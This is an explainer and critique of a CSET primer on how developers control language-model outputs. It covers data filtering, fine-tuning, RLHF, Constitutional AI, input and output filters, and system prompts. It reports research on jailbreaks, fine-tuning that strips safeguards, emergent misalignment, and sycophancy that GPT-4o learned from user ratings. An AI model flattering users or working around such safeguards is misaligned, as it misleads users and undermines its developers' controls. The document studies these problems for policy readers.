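# CSET's "Controlling Large Language Model Outputs: A Primer" as an explainer for policymakers

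## What the primer is, and how its authors chose the reader, the question and the scope

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs: A Primer*, by Jessica Ji, Josh A. Goldstein and Andrew Lohn, is a report on how AI developers try to control what large language models write. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text after being trained on very large amounts of it; ChatGPT runs on one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, published the report in December 2023. It has twelve pages of text and five of endnotes. The authors make no policy recommendations. They explain four groups of methods: editing the text a model learns from, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and filters around the finished model.

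CSET was founded in 2019. In 2023 it had 63 full-time staff, produced more than fifty reports and gave over 300 briefings, according to its annual report (CSET, 2023). Its mission, according to its *Funding Policy*, is to give decision-makers "data-driven analysis". Staff take some of the research agenda from questions that policymakers and other leaders send in, and choose the rest based on what they think decision-makers lack. In the same document, CSET says that it does not advocate for policies, although its publications may assess actions that would serve security interests.

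It is unclear whether any particular office asked for the primer. Ji and colleagues write only that "many people have asked" how developers control a model's text. On the primer's web page, CSET advertises a related post by saying that it has had a lot of questions about LLMs and that the discussion tends to miss some basics. The authors also don't name their intended reader. Judging by the publisher, the plain vocabulary and the last sentence, which is about AI governance and regulation, the reader is probably someone who works on policy, has no technical training and will spend half an hour on the subject.

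### The authors, their interests and their reviewers

Ji was a Research Analyst at CSET when the primer came out and is now a Senior Research Analyst, according to CSET's *CyberAI* page. Before joining CSET, she was a software engineer at Expedia, according to CSET's profile of Jessica Ji. Goldstein was a Research Fellow at the time and still is. He studies online manipulation, especially covert foreign influence operations, according to CSET's profile of Josh A. Goldstein. Lohn, an electrical engineer who came to CSET from the RAND Corporation, was a Senior Fellow and still is. He leads CSET's CyberAI Project, according to a biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026).

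Lohn had two outside ties, and the authors disclose both. By the time of publication he was Director for Emerging Technology on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, under a personnel agreement with CSET. He had finished his part of the work before he started there. While the authors were preparing the primer, he also did paid red-teaming for Meta and OpenAI, trying to make their models misbehave so that the companies could find weak points. The paid work is more relevant to checking the text for bias, because at least six of the 45 endnotes lead to documents by OpenAI or its researchers, but the text shows no obvious favour.

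The authors also cite *Time* magazine's report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour. They complain that outsiders have little information on how well the methods work in the most popular models.

CSET's funding raises a similar question, but a suspicion that AI companies paid for a gentle account would fit a successor to the primer better than the primer. The donor list in CSET's 2023 report includes over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and nothing from any AI company, the nearest being the Musk Foundation. Google Research, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund appear in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and the current list also includes Google.org, Apple, Nvidia and Scale AI.

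Six people gave "feedback and assistance" on the primer. At least three of them belonged to CSET: Helen Toner, now its Executive Director; John Bansemer, whom the National Cryptologic Foundation describes as director of the CyberAI Project; and Krystal Jackson, a visiting junior fellow according to CSET's profile. The others were Karson Elmgren, Rishi Bommasani and Katherine Lee, whose affiliations the primer does not give. Bommasani is the first author of a 2021 paper on foundation models, and Lee co-wrote a study of training data that the primer cites. The draft therefore had competent technical readers, but the acknowledgements don't mention testing it on a legislative aide or an official.

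### How developers make a language model

Ji and colleagues start with tokens, which are the words, parts of words or punctuation marks that an LLM reads and writes. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. In Argonne National Laboratory's example, the text is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11.

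The probabilities come from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in general text, much of it from the open internet. The primer has only one sentence on this, about learning correlations among tokens. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, a later blog post, explains the steps. The model predicts the next word, and the training process compares that prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual word more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word.

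A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer people. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, the second CSET explainer, gives the example of the pre-trained version of GPT-3, which may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)" because the line looks like an exam question. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more specialised datasets, often in several rounds with tests in between.

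Developers then deploy the model. Members of the public may use it through a chatbot, and other companies may build it into their products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI offered GPT-4 both ways without releasing the model itself. If a model is open, anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. The primer describes this as access to a model's "underlying code", which is imprecise because someone who wants to run or retrain the model mainly needs the parameters.

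Parts of this background now need to be reconsidered. The authors write that LLMs do not retrieve information from any single source and have no built-in way to check their output. Argonne National Laboratory now describes models that use a person's documents, databases and software through retrieval and tools, so a current explainer would have to distinguish the model itself from the product built around it. The authors also state without qualification that language models have no underlying understanding of truthfulness. CSET later wrote that experts "disagree fiercely" over whether to speak of models understanding things, which is safer wording because readers will encounter both views.

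### One question and three harms

The primer is short because it covers only one question, how developers control the text a model generates. It leaves out employment, copyright and competition with China, apart from passing mentions of jobs and of Chinese open models. The focus on developers leaves little room for what governments, or the businesses that buy access to a model, could do. Limiting the question to text was natural in 2023 but is a poor choice now. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission about a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models to attack real victims with ordinary hacking tools. How the models used those tools mattered there, and checking the wording of an answer covers only part of that.

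Ji and colleagues give three reasons to want control:

- **Inaccurate information.** People over-rely on LLMs and take false statements for fact. A user might follow wrong health advice, or lose faith in a candidate over something untrue.
- **Biased or toxic text**, which can do harm without being false, particularly to children and other vulnerable people.
- **Malicious use**, from help with hacking, scams and disinformation to the much-discussed case of someone learning to make a bomb or a bioweapon. On that last case the authors add that researchers still need to compare the risk with what anyone can find on Google.

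The primer's three-item list is explicitly not a full taxonomy, but it is easy to remember. The items overlap because the first two describe the text and the third describes the user's purpose. A propagandist's false article, for example, belongs under both the first and the third. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Refusing a request makes sense against a would-be bomb-maker but does not help a patient who needs a correct answer.

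The authors do not carry the distinction through to the four method sections. None of those sections deals with false statements as such, although inaccuracy is the first harm on the list. The only remedy mentioned is in an endnote about research on grounding answers in factual sources. A reader worried about invented facts would find a good account of the problem, but four methods aimed mostly at other things. A small table of methods against harms would have exposed the gap.

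### Order, vocabulary and evidence

The primer's single figure places the control methods along the stages of development, and the text follows the same order. This order suits policy readers because it shows several points at which someone can intervene. It also prepares them for the later argument about open models, since a person who downloads a model can skip whatever the original developer would have done at the end. However, the order makes the methods look more separate than they are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has its own heading after supervised fine-tuning, though the authors explain that both are kinds of fine-tuning. A method's place in the order also doesn't indicate how strong it is.

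The primer uses the word "alignment" only in a footnote, where the authors write that these practices can be thought of as aligning models with their developers' policies, and that alignment research more broadly concerns human values or intentions. This spares readers a term with several meanings. But the distinction between developers' policies and human values or intentions deserved a paragraph, because a model can follow its developer's policy perfectly while many people object to the policy. The authors return to this only in the conclusion, in a sentence on legitimate disagreements about what counts as harmful.

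The primer uses no formulas and mostly doesn't need them, but one might have helped. The usual measure of error in pre-training is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.41, the error is about 0.89; if training raises the probability to 0.60, the error falls to about 0.51. This calculation rewards truth only insofar as the training text is true, which supports the warning about accuracy better than a general remark about what machines understand.

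The primer's evidence is in its 45 endnotes. This keeps the pages readable and lets a sceptic check the claims, but the authors left too much there. The main text gives no figure for how well any method works. It introduces studies with "one study found" and describes effects as "significant" or as showing "some promise". It also says that users inappropriately cite LLMs, but the best story, a *New York Times* article about a lawyer who used ChatGPT, appears only in the endnote for that claim. Companies publish little about leading commercial models, which excuses the missing numbers for those models but not for the published experiments that the authors cite.

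### The "improv machine"

The authors compare an LLM to an improv actor, an image Toner had proposed in TIME in May 2023. She wanted a middle ground between treating a chatbot as a person, which leads people to read feelings into its output, and calling it "autocomplete on steroids", which doesn't explain why it writes working code. An improv actor can continue any scene plausibly. If the scene calls for a scholar's biography, the actor gives the facts he remembers and makes up the rest, which is roughly how a chatbot comes to cite a study that does not exist.

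Ji and colleagues say that improv machines are good at replicating patterns but cannot verify what they produce. They leave out Toner's point that the comparison allows for models to be surprisingly capable, and her warning that it might stop fitting because of greater scale or new ways of shaping and constraining outputs. Those ways of shaping and constraining outputs are the subject of the primer, but it introduces the comparison before the methods and doesn't discuss whether it still fits a model after they have been applied. CSET's second explainer addresses that question and concludes that reinforcement learning produces models that can't accurately be described as simply predicting the most likely next word.

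The primer's comparison of chatbots to improv could have explained more. The AI Incident Database, which makes the same comparison, points out that Microsoft's chatbot received instructions the user couldn't see before each conversation began. In improv terms, a developer controls the output partly by setting the scene, which a newcomer can grasp immediately.

### No recommendations, and a one-page version

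CSET's rules allowed the primer to do more than explain. CSET's 2023 report mentions turning findings into "concrete policy recommendations", and in February 2024 the CyberAI team helped to write a submission to the US standards agency NIST that compiled recommendations from CSET's work. In his 2026 testimony, Lohn argued for mandatory cybersecurity standards for large AI developers and for more money to enforce chip export controls. The primer does not say why it makes no recommendations. A fair defence is that it is hard to recommend a method without knowing how well it works, and the primer says that outsiders mostly cannot know this. It could still have listed questions for officials to ask companies.

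CSET also issued a one-page version, *Summary of “Controlling Large Language Models”*. It seems to be one of the "reports on a page" that CSET described in its 2023 report as an experiment in responding to decision-makers. It keeps the three harms, the four methods, the difficulty with open models and the main caution, that today's methods are "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". It omits the figure, the endnotes and every explanation of how a method works. The page is close to the executive summary that opens the full brief, so its main advantage is that it is easier to hand out.

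In the full text, the authors qualify the danger of weapons information by asking how much a model adds to what a search engine already provides. CSET's summary page names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but omits this qualification, so someone who reads only the summary gets a more alarming message with less reasoning to support it.

The sledgehammer line has little support, even in the full brief. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a model that, after training or filtering against violent content, cannot describe the plot of an R-rated film. The endnote cites a February 2023 post on X in which one user complained that Bing's chatbot kept removing its own answers. A few pages earlier, the brief cites better evidence from a study in which filtering a model's training data reduced harmful text but also lowered scores on standard tests. The summary is under 300 words,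 so it had room for a sentence about that study.

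## How the primer explains training methods, checked against its sources

Ji and colleagues spend just over three pages on the training methods. Most of this agrees with the papers in their endnotes, with three exceptions that matter to anyone who wants to reuse the text. Their figure for the size of training datasets was probably at least ten times too high, their evidence on correcting bias comes from image models, and the paper they cite for their warning about RLHF describes a different failure.

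### Editing the pre-training data

Before pre-training starts, developers can remove documents that teach things they don't want a model to learn. Because there are hundreds of millions of documents, they use software to filter them, usually a list of banned words or a small model that scores each document. Ji and colleagues warn that the results are hard to predict. They write that in one study, filtering made harmful text less likely, but the filtered models "consistently performed worse" on standard tests. They expect developers of large models to rely on other methods.

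That study is *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, by Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021). They wrote four short sentences typical of racist or nationalist rhetoric and added each one after the opening text of every web page in their collection. A language model then calculated how probable the sentence was as a continuation. If a racist slogan follows naturally from a page, the page probably has the same outlook. They first filtered the pages with a blocklist of banned words, then removed those with the highest probabilities, and trained small models (355 million parameters, about 500 times fewer than GPT-3) on the different versions of the collection.

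| Training data | Accuracy at guessing a passage's last word | Perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 41.26 | 0.93 |
| Blocklist only | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
| Blocklist and all four sentences | 67.54% | 43.49 | 0.78 |
| Blocklist and the best single sentence | 69.13% | 44.18 | 0.75 |

Ngo and colleagues call the loss "marginal", a word the primer leaves out. When they filtered with all four sentences, accuracy fell by less than half a point and perplexity worsened by about 5%. The primer's "consistently" is also too strong, because three of the four models filtered with a single sentence beat the unfiltered model on accuracy. One of them did so by only a hundredth of a point, and every filtered model did worse on perplexity. In fairness, Ngo and colleagues write in their main text that the unfiltered models did best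 on both tests, and they report the exceptions only in an appendix.

The same paper contains better support for the primer's caution. Eleven evaluators labelled a sample of the pages, and they judged 83% of those the filter would have removed to be harmless and 9% harmful. Pages that explained or argued against hateful views made up 5.9% of what the filter would have removed and 0.8% of what it would have kept. The primer could have used these figures to illustrate its line about sledgehammers and scalpels.

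The primer also cites a larger study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, without giving its results. In it, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently edited data. Removing toxic pages reduced toxic output but weakened general performance, while removing low-quality pages improved performance but made toxic output more common. The paper also lists the filters behind 17 well-known models, from BERT to LLaMA. All of them had a quality filter, but only four had a toxicity filter. So the primer's expectation was a fair description of practice in 2023.

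The primer's account of filtering training data is out of date for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version, used later in training, passed those documents to a small classifier for review and used less than 1% of the computing power for training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

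O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within several hundred. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it through a search tool. The tests also measured factual knowledge as a proxy for the ability to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues add that several leading developers now mention filtering their pre-training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the removal worked.

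### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous skill from a much larger model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, it removed cyberattack material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed 9.5 points of a gain of about 57 points.

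It would be a mistake for an updated primer to cite this as a case of pre-training filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) places the cuts in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning.

The late start is one possible reason why the effect was so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. Another is the difference in subject. A model can answer most questions without knowing facts about viruses, but hacking requires much of the same knowledge as programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability. It is hard to tell from two cases which reason matters more.

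### "Hundreds of terabytes"

Ji and colleagues write that even developers can't fully see what is in their training data, because pre-training often takes "hundreds of terabytes". They cite a *Washington Post* article about the websites in such data. The figure is easy to test. Meta trained Llama 2, a leading open model of 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, and a token of English text takes up about 4 bytes:

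2,000,000,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 8,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 8 terabytes.

The 2.49 trillion tokens behind an earlier Google model come to about 10 terabytes. The primer's preceding endnote cites the Pile, a well-known public dataset, and the cited title gives its size as 800 gigabytes. The primer's figure may refer to raw web data before cleaning, which is far larger. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes. The figure has also become less wrong with time, since in 2025 Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 144 terabytes, for its Qwen3 models.

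The primer's argument doesn't depend on the larger number, since a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would still need more than 11,000 years to read Llama 2's training text. But the larger number is the kind of figure a busy reader copies into a memo.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses the same calculation as pre-training, but on different text. Someone prepares examples, each consisting of a request and a good answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the good answer more probable. The primer's explanation of "supervised" is misleading. Ji and colleagues write that labelled data saves the model from having to learn patterns in the data. But the label is just the answer that someone wants, and the purpose of fine-tuning is for the model to learn the pattern that connects requests with good answers.

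The primer's explanation of instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, is better supported. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering, and wrote ten templates for each that turned its entries into instructions. They fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on the result. To check whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they left out every dataset of a given type, such as translation, and then tested the model on that type. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no worked examples.

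The primer correctly describes the improvement as significant but leaves out its limits. Instruction tuning helped on only three of seven tasks that were close to plain text completion. It also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. In 2022, however, another Google team improved much smaller models by instruction tuning them on a wider range of tasks.

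The primer is about language models, but its evidence on bias comes from a study that used only image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Ji and colleagues write that fine-tuning can compensate for bias inherited from pre-training, and cite a paper by Wang and Russakovsky (2023), now titled *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. In one experiment, Wang and Russakovsky took a model with a strong gender bias and fine-tuned it to recognise features in photographs of celebrities. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the model wrongly reported a feature. By changing how strongly the feature was correlated with gender in the fine-tuning photographs, they cut the bias almost in half and maintained the model's accuracy.

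The primer doesn't tell its reader that the study is about images. The example beside the citation, about a model that produces only pictures of male doctors, might lead an attentive reader to suspect this, but it describes an image generator, which is a third kind of system. The claim may well be true of text. Wang and Russakovsky mention earlier language research in which the fine-tuning data mattered more for bias than the pre-training data, and the primer should have cited that work instead.

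Researchers have since found a side effect of fine-tuning that a current explainer would need to cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the model answered with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a selected set. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class.

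*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later research and reports that fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice produces the same effect in models from several developers. Such a model may still refuse a plainly harmful request, so testing only refusals can miss the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note that the damage also varies across questions. They tried different training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere. A company that fine-tunes a model for one purpose therefore has reason to test it on others. The primer describes fine-tuning as specialisation, which wouldn't suggest the need for such tests.

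### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The primer describes the steps of RLHF correctly. People rank a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. It has no example, though, and this is the method that most needs one. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model tends to give one of three answers. The scores and probabilities here are invented:

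| Answer | Annotator's rank | Reward score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four days, if you chilled it quickly | 1 | 2.0 | 20% | 63% |
| A few days | 2 | 0.8 | 30% | 29% |
| About two weeks | 3 | −1.0 | 50% | 8% |

The annotator only ranks the answers. Training splits the ranking into pairs and adjusts the reward model until its scores predict which answer in each pair the annotator ranked higher. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. The scores of the best and worst answers about rice differ by 3, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the best one is about 95%.

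In the last step, the language model tries out answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps it from abandoning normal language to get higher scores. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal result is to multiply each old probability by $e^{\text{score}}$ and rescale so that they add up to 100%, which gives the last column. Developers usually set the weight much lower, which allows bigger changes. Training approaches the ideal result through many small updates. No step checks the facts about rice, so if the annotator had believed the answer was two weeks, the model would have learned that just as efficiently.

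Ji and colleagues take their figure of 40 contractors from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described this procedure. The contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The primer cites this paper but omits that result, which is odd because it presents no method for reducing inaccuracy.

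Two other details in Ouyang's paper would have helped a policy reader. First, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so "human preferences" here means the majority view of a small group following OpenAI's guidelines. Second, the procedure began with supervised fine-tuning on answers the contractors had written. The primer contrasts RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, saying the latter doesn't necessarily steer a model by any sense of right and wrong, but in OpenAI's procedure both methods did.

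The primer presents reinforcement learning mainly as a way to control a model. By 2026, developers were also using it on a large scale to make models more capable. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro this way on hundreds of kinds of tasks, and the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased, according to Maier. This was partly because the training included security tasks. An official who hears that a model has had "more reinforcement learning" shouldn't assume that it is safer.

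### Bad feedback and wrong goals

Ji and colleagues warn that a "poorly designed feedback process" may teach a model to win approval without giving users what they want. This is a real problem, but the endnote cites *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which is about what can go wrong when the feedback is correct.

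In one of their examples, a simulated agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It gains points for correct visits and loses points for wrong ones, and during training it has an expert partner who always knows the order. The scoring is sound, but following the partner earns as many points as learning the order, and the agent learns to follow. When the researchers give it a partner who visits the spheres in the wrong order, it follows that partner too and keeps losing points.

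OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the primer's sentence much better. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. In May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because people often like agreement, the model learned to agree with them. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

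A regulator needs to ask different questions about the two problems. For a case like GPT-4o, it makes sense to ask which signals go into the reward, who provides them and what happens when they conflict. A regulator who asked only those questions about the sphere-visiting agent would find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to ask whether the developer has tested the model in situations that differ from its training, especially ones where a lazy or harmful strategy would lead to different behavior than the intended one. Someone who relied on the primer's sentence would ask only about the design of the feedback.

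### Constitutional AI

The primer covers Constitutional AI in one paragraph. Ji and colleagues write that researchers supply a list of principles and "essentially ask another model to evaluate and revise" the outputs. This description merges the two stages described in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022), in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method.

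The first stage is a form of supervised fine-tuning. A model already trained to be helpful receives a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and often complies. The researchers then show the model its answer with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and ask it, rather than another model, to criticise and rewrite the answer. They repeat this several times and fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers.

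The second stage does use another model, but only to judge answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and the other model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human rankings of harmlessness in training a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. The primer would therefore have been clearer if it had presented Constitutional AI as a variant of RLHF with a different source of rankings, rather than as an alternative to it.

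The primer also contradicts itself on human labels. It first states that Constitutional AI "does not rely on human labels or annotations" and two sentences later that it needs "far fewer". The second statement is correct. Bai and colleagues used AI judgements for about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness, but still used about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. People had also written the principles and some 42,000 of the provocative requests. The method eliminated the human labelling of harmful answers. For a policymaker this is a substantial benefit, given what the primer reports elsewhere about how such work affects the people who do it.

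Anthropic still uses a constitution in 2026, but it is no longer the list of short rules that the primer describes. In January, Anthropic published a much longer document explaining why it wants its Claude models to have certain values and which should take priority when they conflict. According to Anthropic, the document guides several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers.

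## How the primer explains filters, monitoring and open models

Even a well-trained model sometimes produces text that its developer doesn't want, so developers also add checks. Ji and colleagues explain these in little more than a page. Input filters check the user's request, and output filters check the model's answer. They note that many of the tools come from social media moderation. The explanation is accurate, but it has no worked example or figures, so it is hard to tell which checks stop the most unwanted text.

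### One request through the controls

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to make the gas.

A program screens the user's request before the model receives it. If the request looks dangerous, the program blocks it and gives the user a warning or a refusal. Screening catches blunt requests, but it can't distinguish a worried parent from a poisoner who types the same words.

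Another language model may then rewrite the request, for instance by adding that the user wants safety advice. Ji and colleagues write that this may give some protection against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. They cite OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, an image generator, but identify this source only in an endnote. Rewriting suits image generators because many descriptions can lead to an acceptable picture. It is riskier with a factual question because the safer version may no longer be the question the user asked.

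If a request reaches the model, the model may refuse because of its training. The primer says that prompt screening can have "a similar effect". The result may look similar to the user, but a later experiment at Anthropic found that adding filters prevented far more harmful answers than safety training did. The experiment, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used a sample of prompts that testers had written to extract weapons information from Claude. A version without safety training gave a detailed answer to about 16% of them. The figure is low probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the safeguards. Safety training reduced the share only to about 14%. Adding a filter on the prompts reduced it to 2%, and adding another on the answers reduced it to 0.5%. These early filters also refused about 44% of ordinary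 traffic. An improved version covering the same kinds of weapons stopped even more of the prompts and wrongly refused only about 1.74% of traffic, though the testers hadn't designed their prompts to beat it.

An output filter can judge what the model actually wrote, so it could pass a list of products that shouldn't be mixed and stop instructions for hurting someone. But it doesn't normally check facts. If the model wrongly said two products were safe to mix, a filter for toxic language would let the sentence through.

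Once the user has the answer, the only remaining controls are monitoring and user reports. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across requests, such as a long series of innocent-looking questions that together produce dangerous instructions, though by then the person may already have the answers. The primer doesn't mention that user reports can miss harmful answers, because people have no reason to report dangerous instructions they wanted or false answers they believe.

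Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, which the primer doesn't mention. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including from business customers. Anthropic said this would help it detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. Policymakers may have more to contribute on this trade-off between privacy and security than on the design of a filter.

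### The evidence on toxicity filters

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* says that output filters have "demonstrably positive effects" on toxicity. It cites *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continued passages of web text. The model wrote up to four drafts, and the filter returned the first one that a toxicity classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it returned the least toxic draft.

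Welbl and colleagues then used a separate automatic scorer to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The filter cut this rate from 87% to 31% when the opening passage was itself toxic, and from 44% to 5% when it wasn't. The filter therefore helped, although a small model that continues web pages is very different from a chatbot.

Human raters agreed that the methods in the study reduced toxicity. But after strong measures, they judged that most of the text the automatic scorer still flagged as toxic was harmless. Words for identity groups caused many of these false alarms. In one version of the model, trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the flagged passages contained the word "gay".

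The paper's evidence of harm to minority groups comes mainly from filtering the training data. A model trained on unfiltered data predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made its predictions worse for the sentences about women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the dialect of white users.

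The output filter raised prediction error by a similarly small amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13 per token. Welbl and colleagues warn that this is weak reassurance, because even a biased output filter would hardly change this measure. If a filter lets through at least a share $\epsilon$ of the drafts on any subject, the error on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ per token. Users would notice if a filter blocked nine in ten sentences about actresses, but if each sentence were 20 tokens long, the error would rise by at most $\ln(10)/20$, or about 0.12 per token, from an ordinary level of about 3.4.

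*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) has more direct evidence, because its methods include using a toxicity detector to steer a model as it generates text. Detoxified models became worse at continuing text in African-American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. Ji and colleagues mention harm to minority groups only in connection with training data, and their paragraph on output filters describes the benefit but not this harm.

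The primer's account of labelling also needs an update. The primer says that toxicity filters rely on human-labelled data and that the labelling often harms workers' mental health. For Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues instead wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate examples of both. Contractors supplied only harmless requests. Developers can now build a filter while having people read much less harmful text.

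### System prompts

The primer never discusses system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each user's request. This is the most serious omission in its account of how finished models are controlled. System prompts weren't new or obscure when the primer was published in December 2023, and Microsoft's chatbot had already been running on hidden instructions of this kind. Any business that builds a product on someone else's model can write its own system prompt without training the model.

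*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that tells a model to avoid content about real public figures. If a user then asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift, the model should refuse, because its training gives the system prompt priority over the user. Instructions can come in several layers. The company that made the model sets rules that nobody else can override, the business that deploys it adds instructions within those rules, and the user's instructions have the lowest priority. Often none of them can read all the others' instructions.

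Unlike a filter, a system prompt depends on the model to follow it. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory evidence on how reliably models do so. In some studies, explicit instructions about values reduced unsafe answers. In others, models remained unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions, or the system prompt made them more biased. They warn of a "false sense of control", which is especially relevant to officials because a system prompt is in plain language, so someone with no technical training can read it and assume that the model will follow it.

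### Sledgehammers and scalpels

The post about Bing only weakly supports the primer's line about sledgehammers and its example of the R-rated film. The endnote's quotation from the post mentions neither films nor violence. At most, the post shows an output filter acting after the user has started reading.

Better evidence now exists from Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a 2026 successor, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The important tests were for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

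| Version | Result against attacks | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of testing | About 44% |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only, 2025 | Blocked over 95% of generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |
| Successor, 2026 | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% |

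The prototype was very imprecise. The later versions are much more precise, and the extra computing they need fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The successor flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so its wrongful refusals can't be more common than that.

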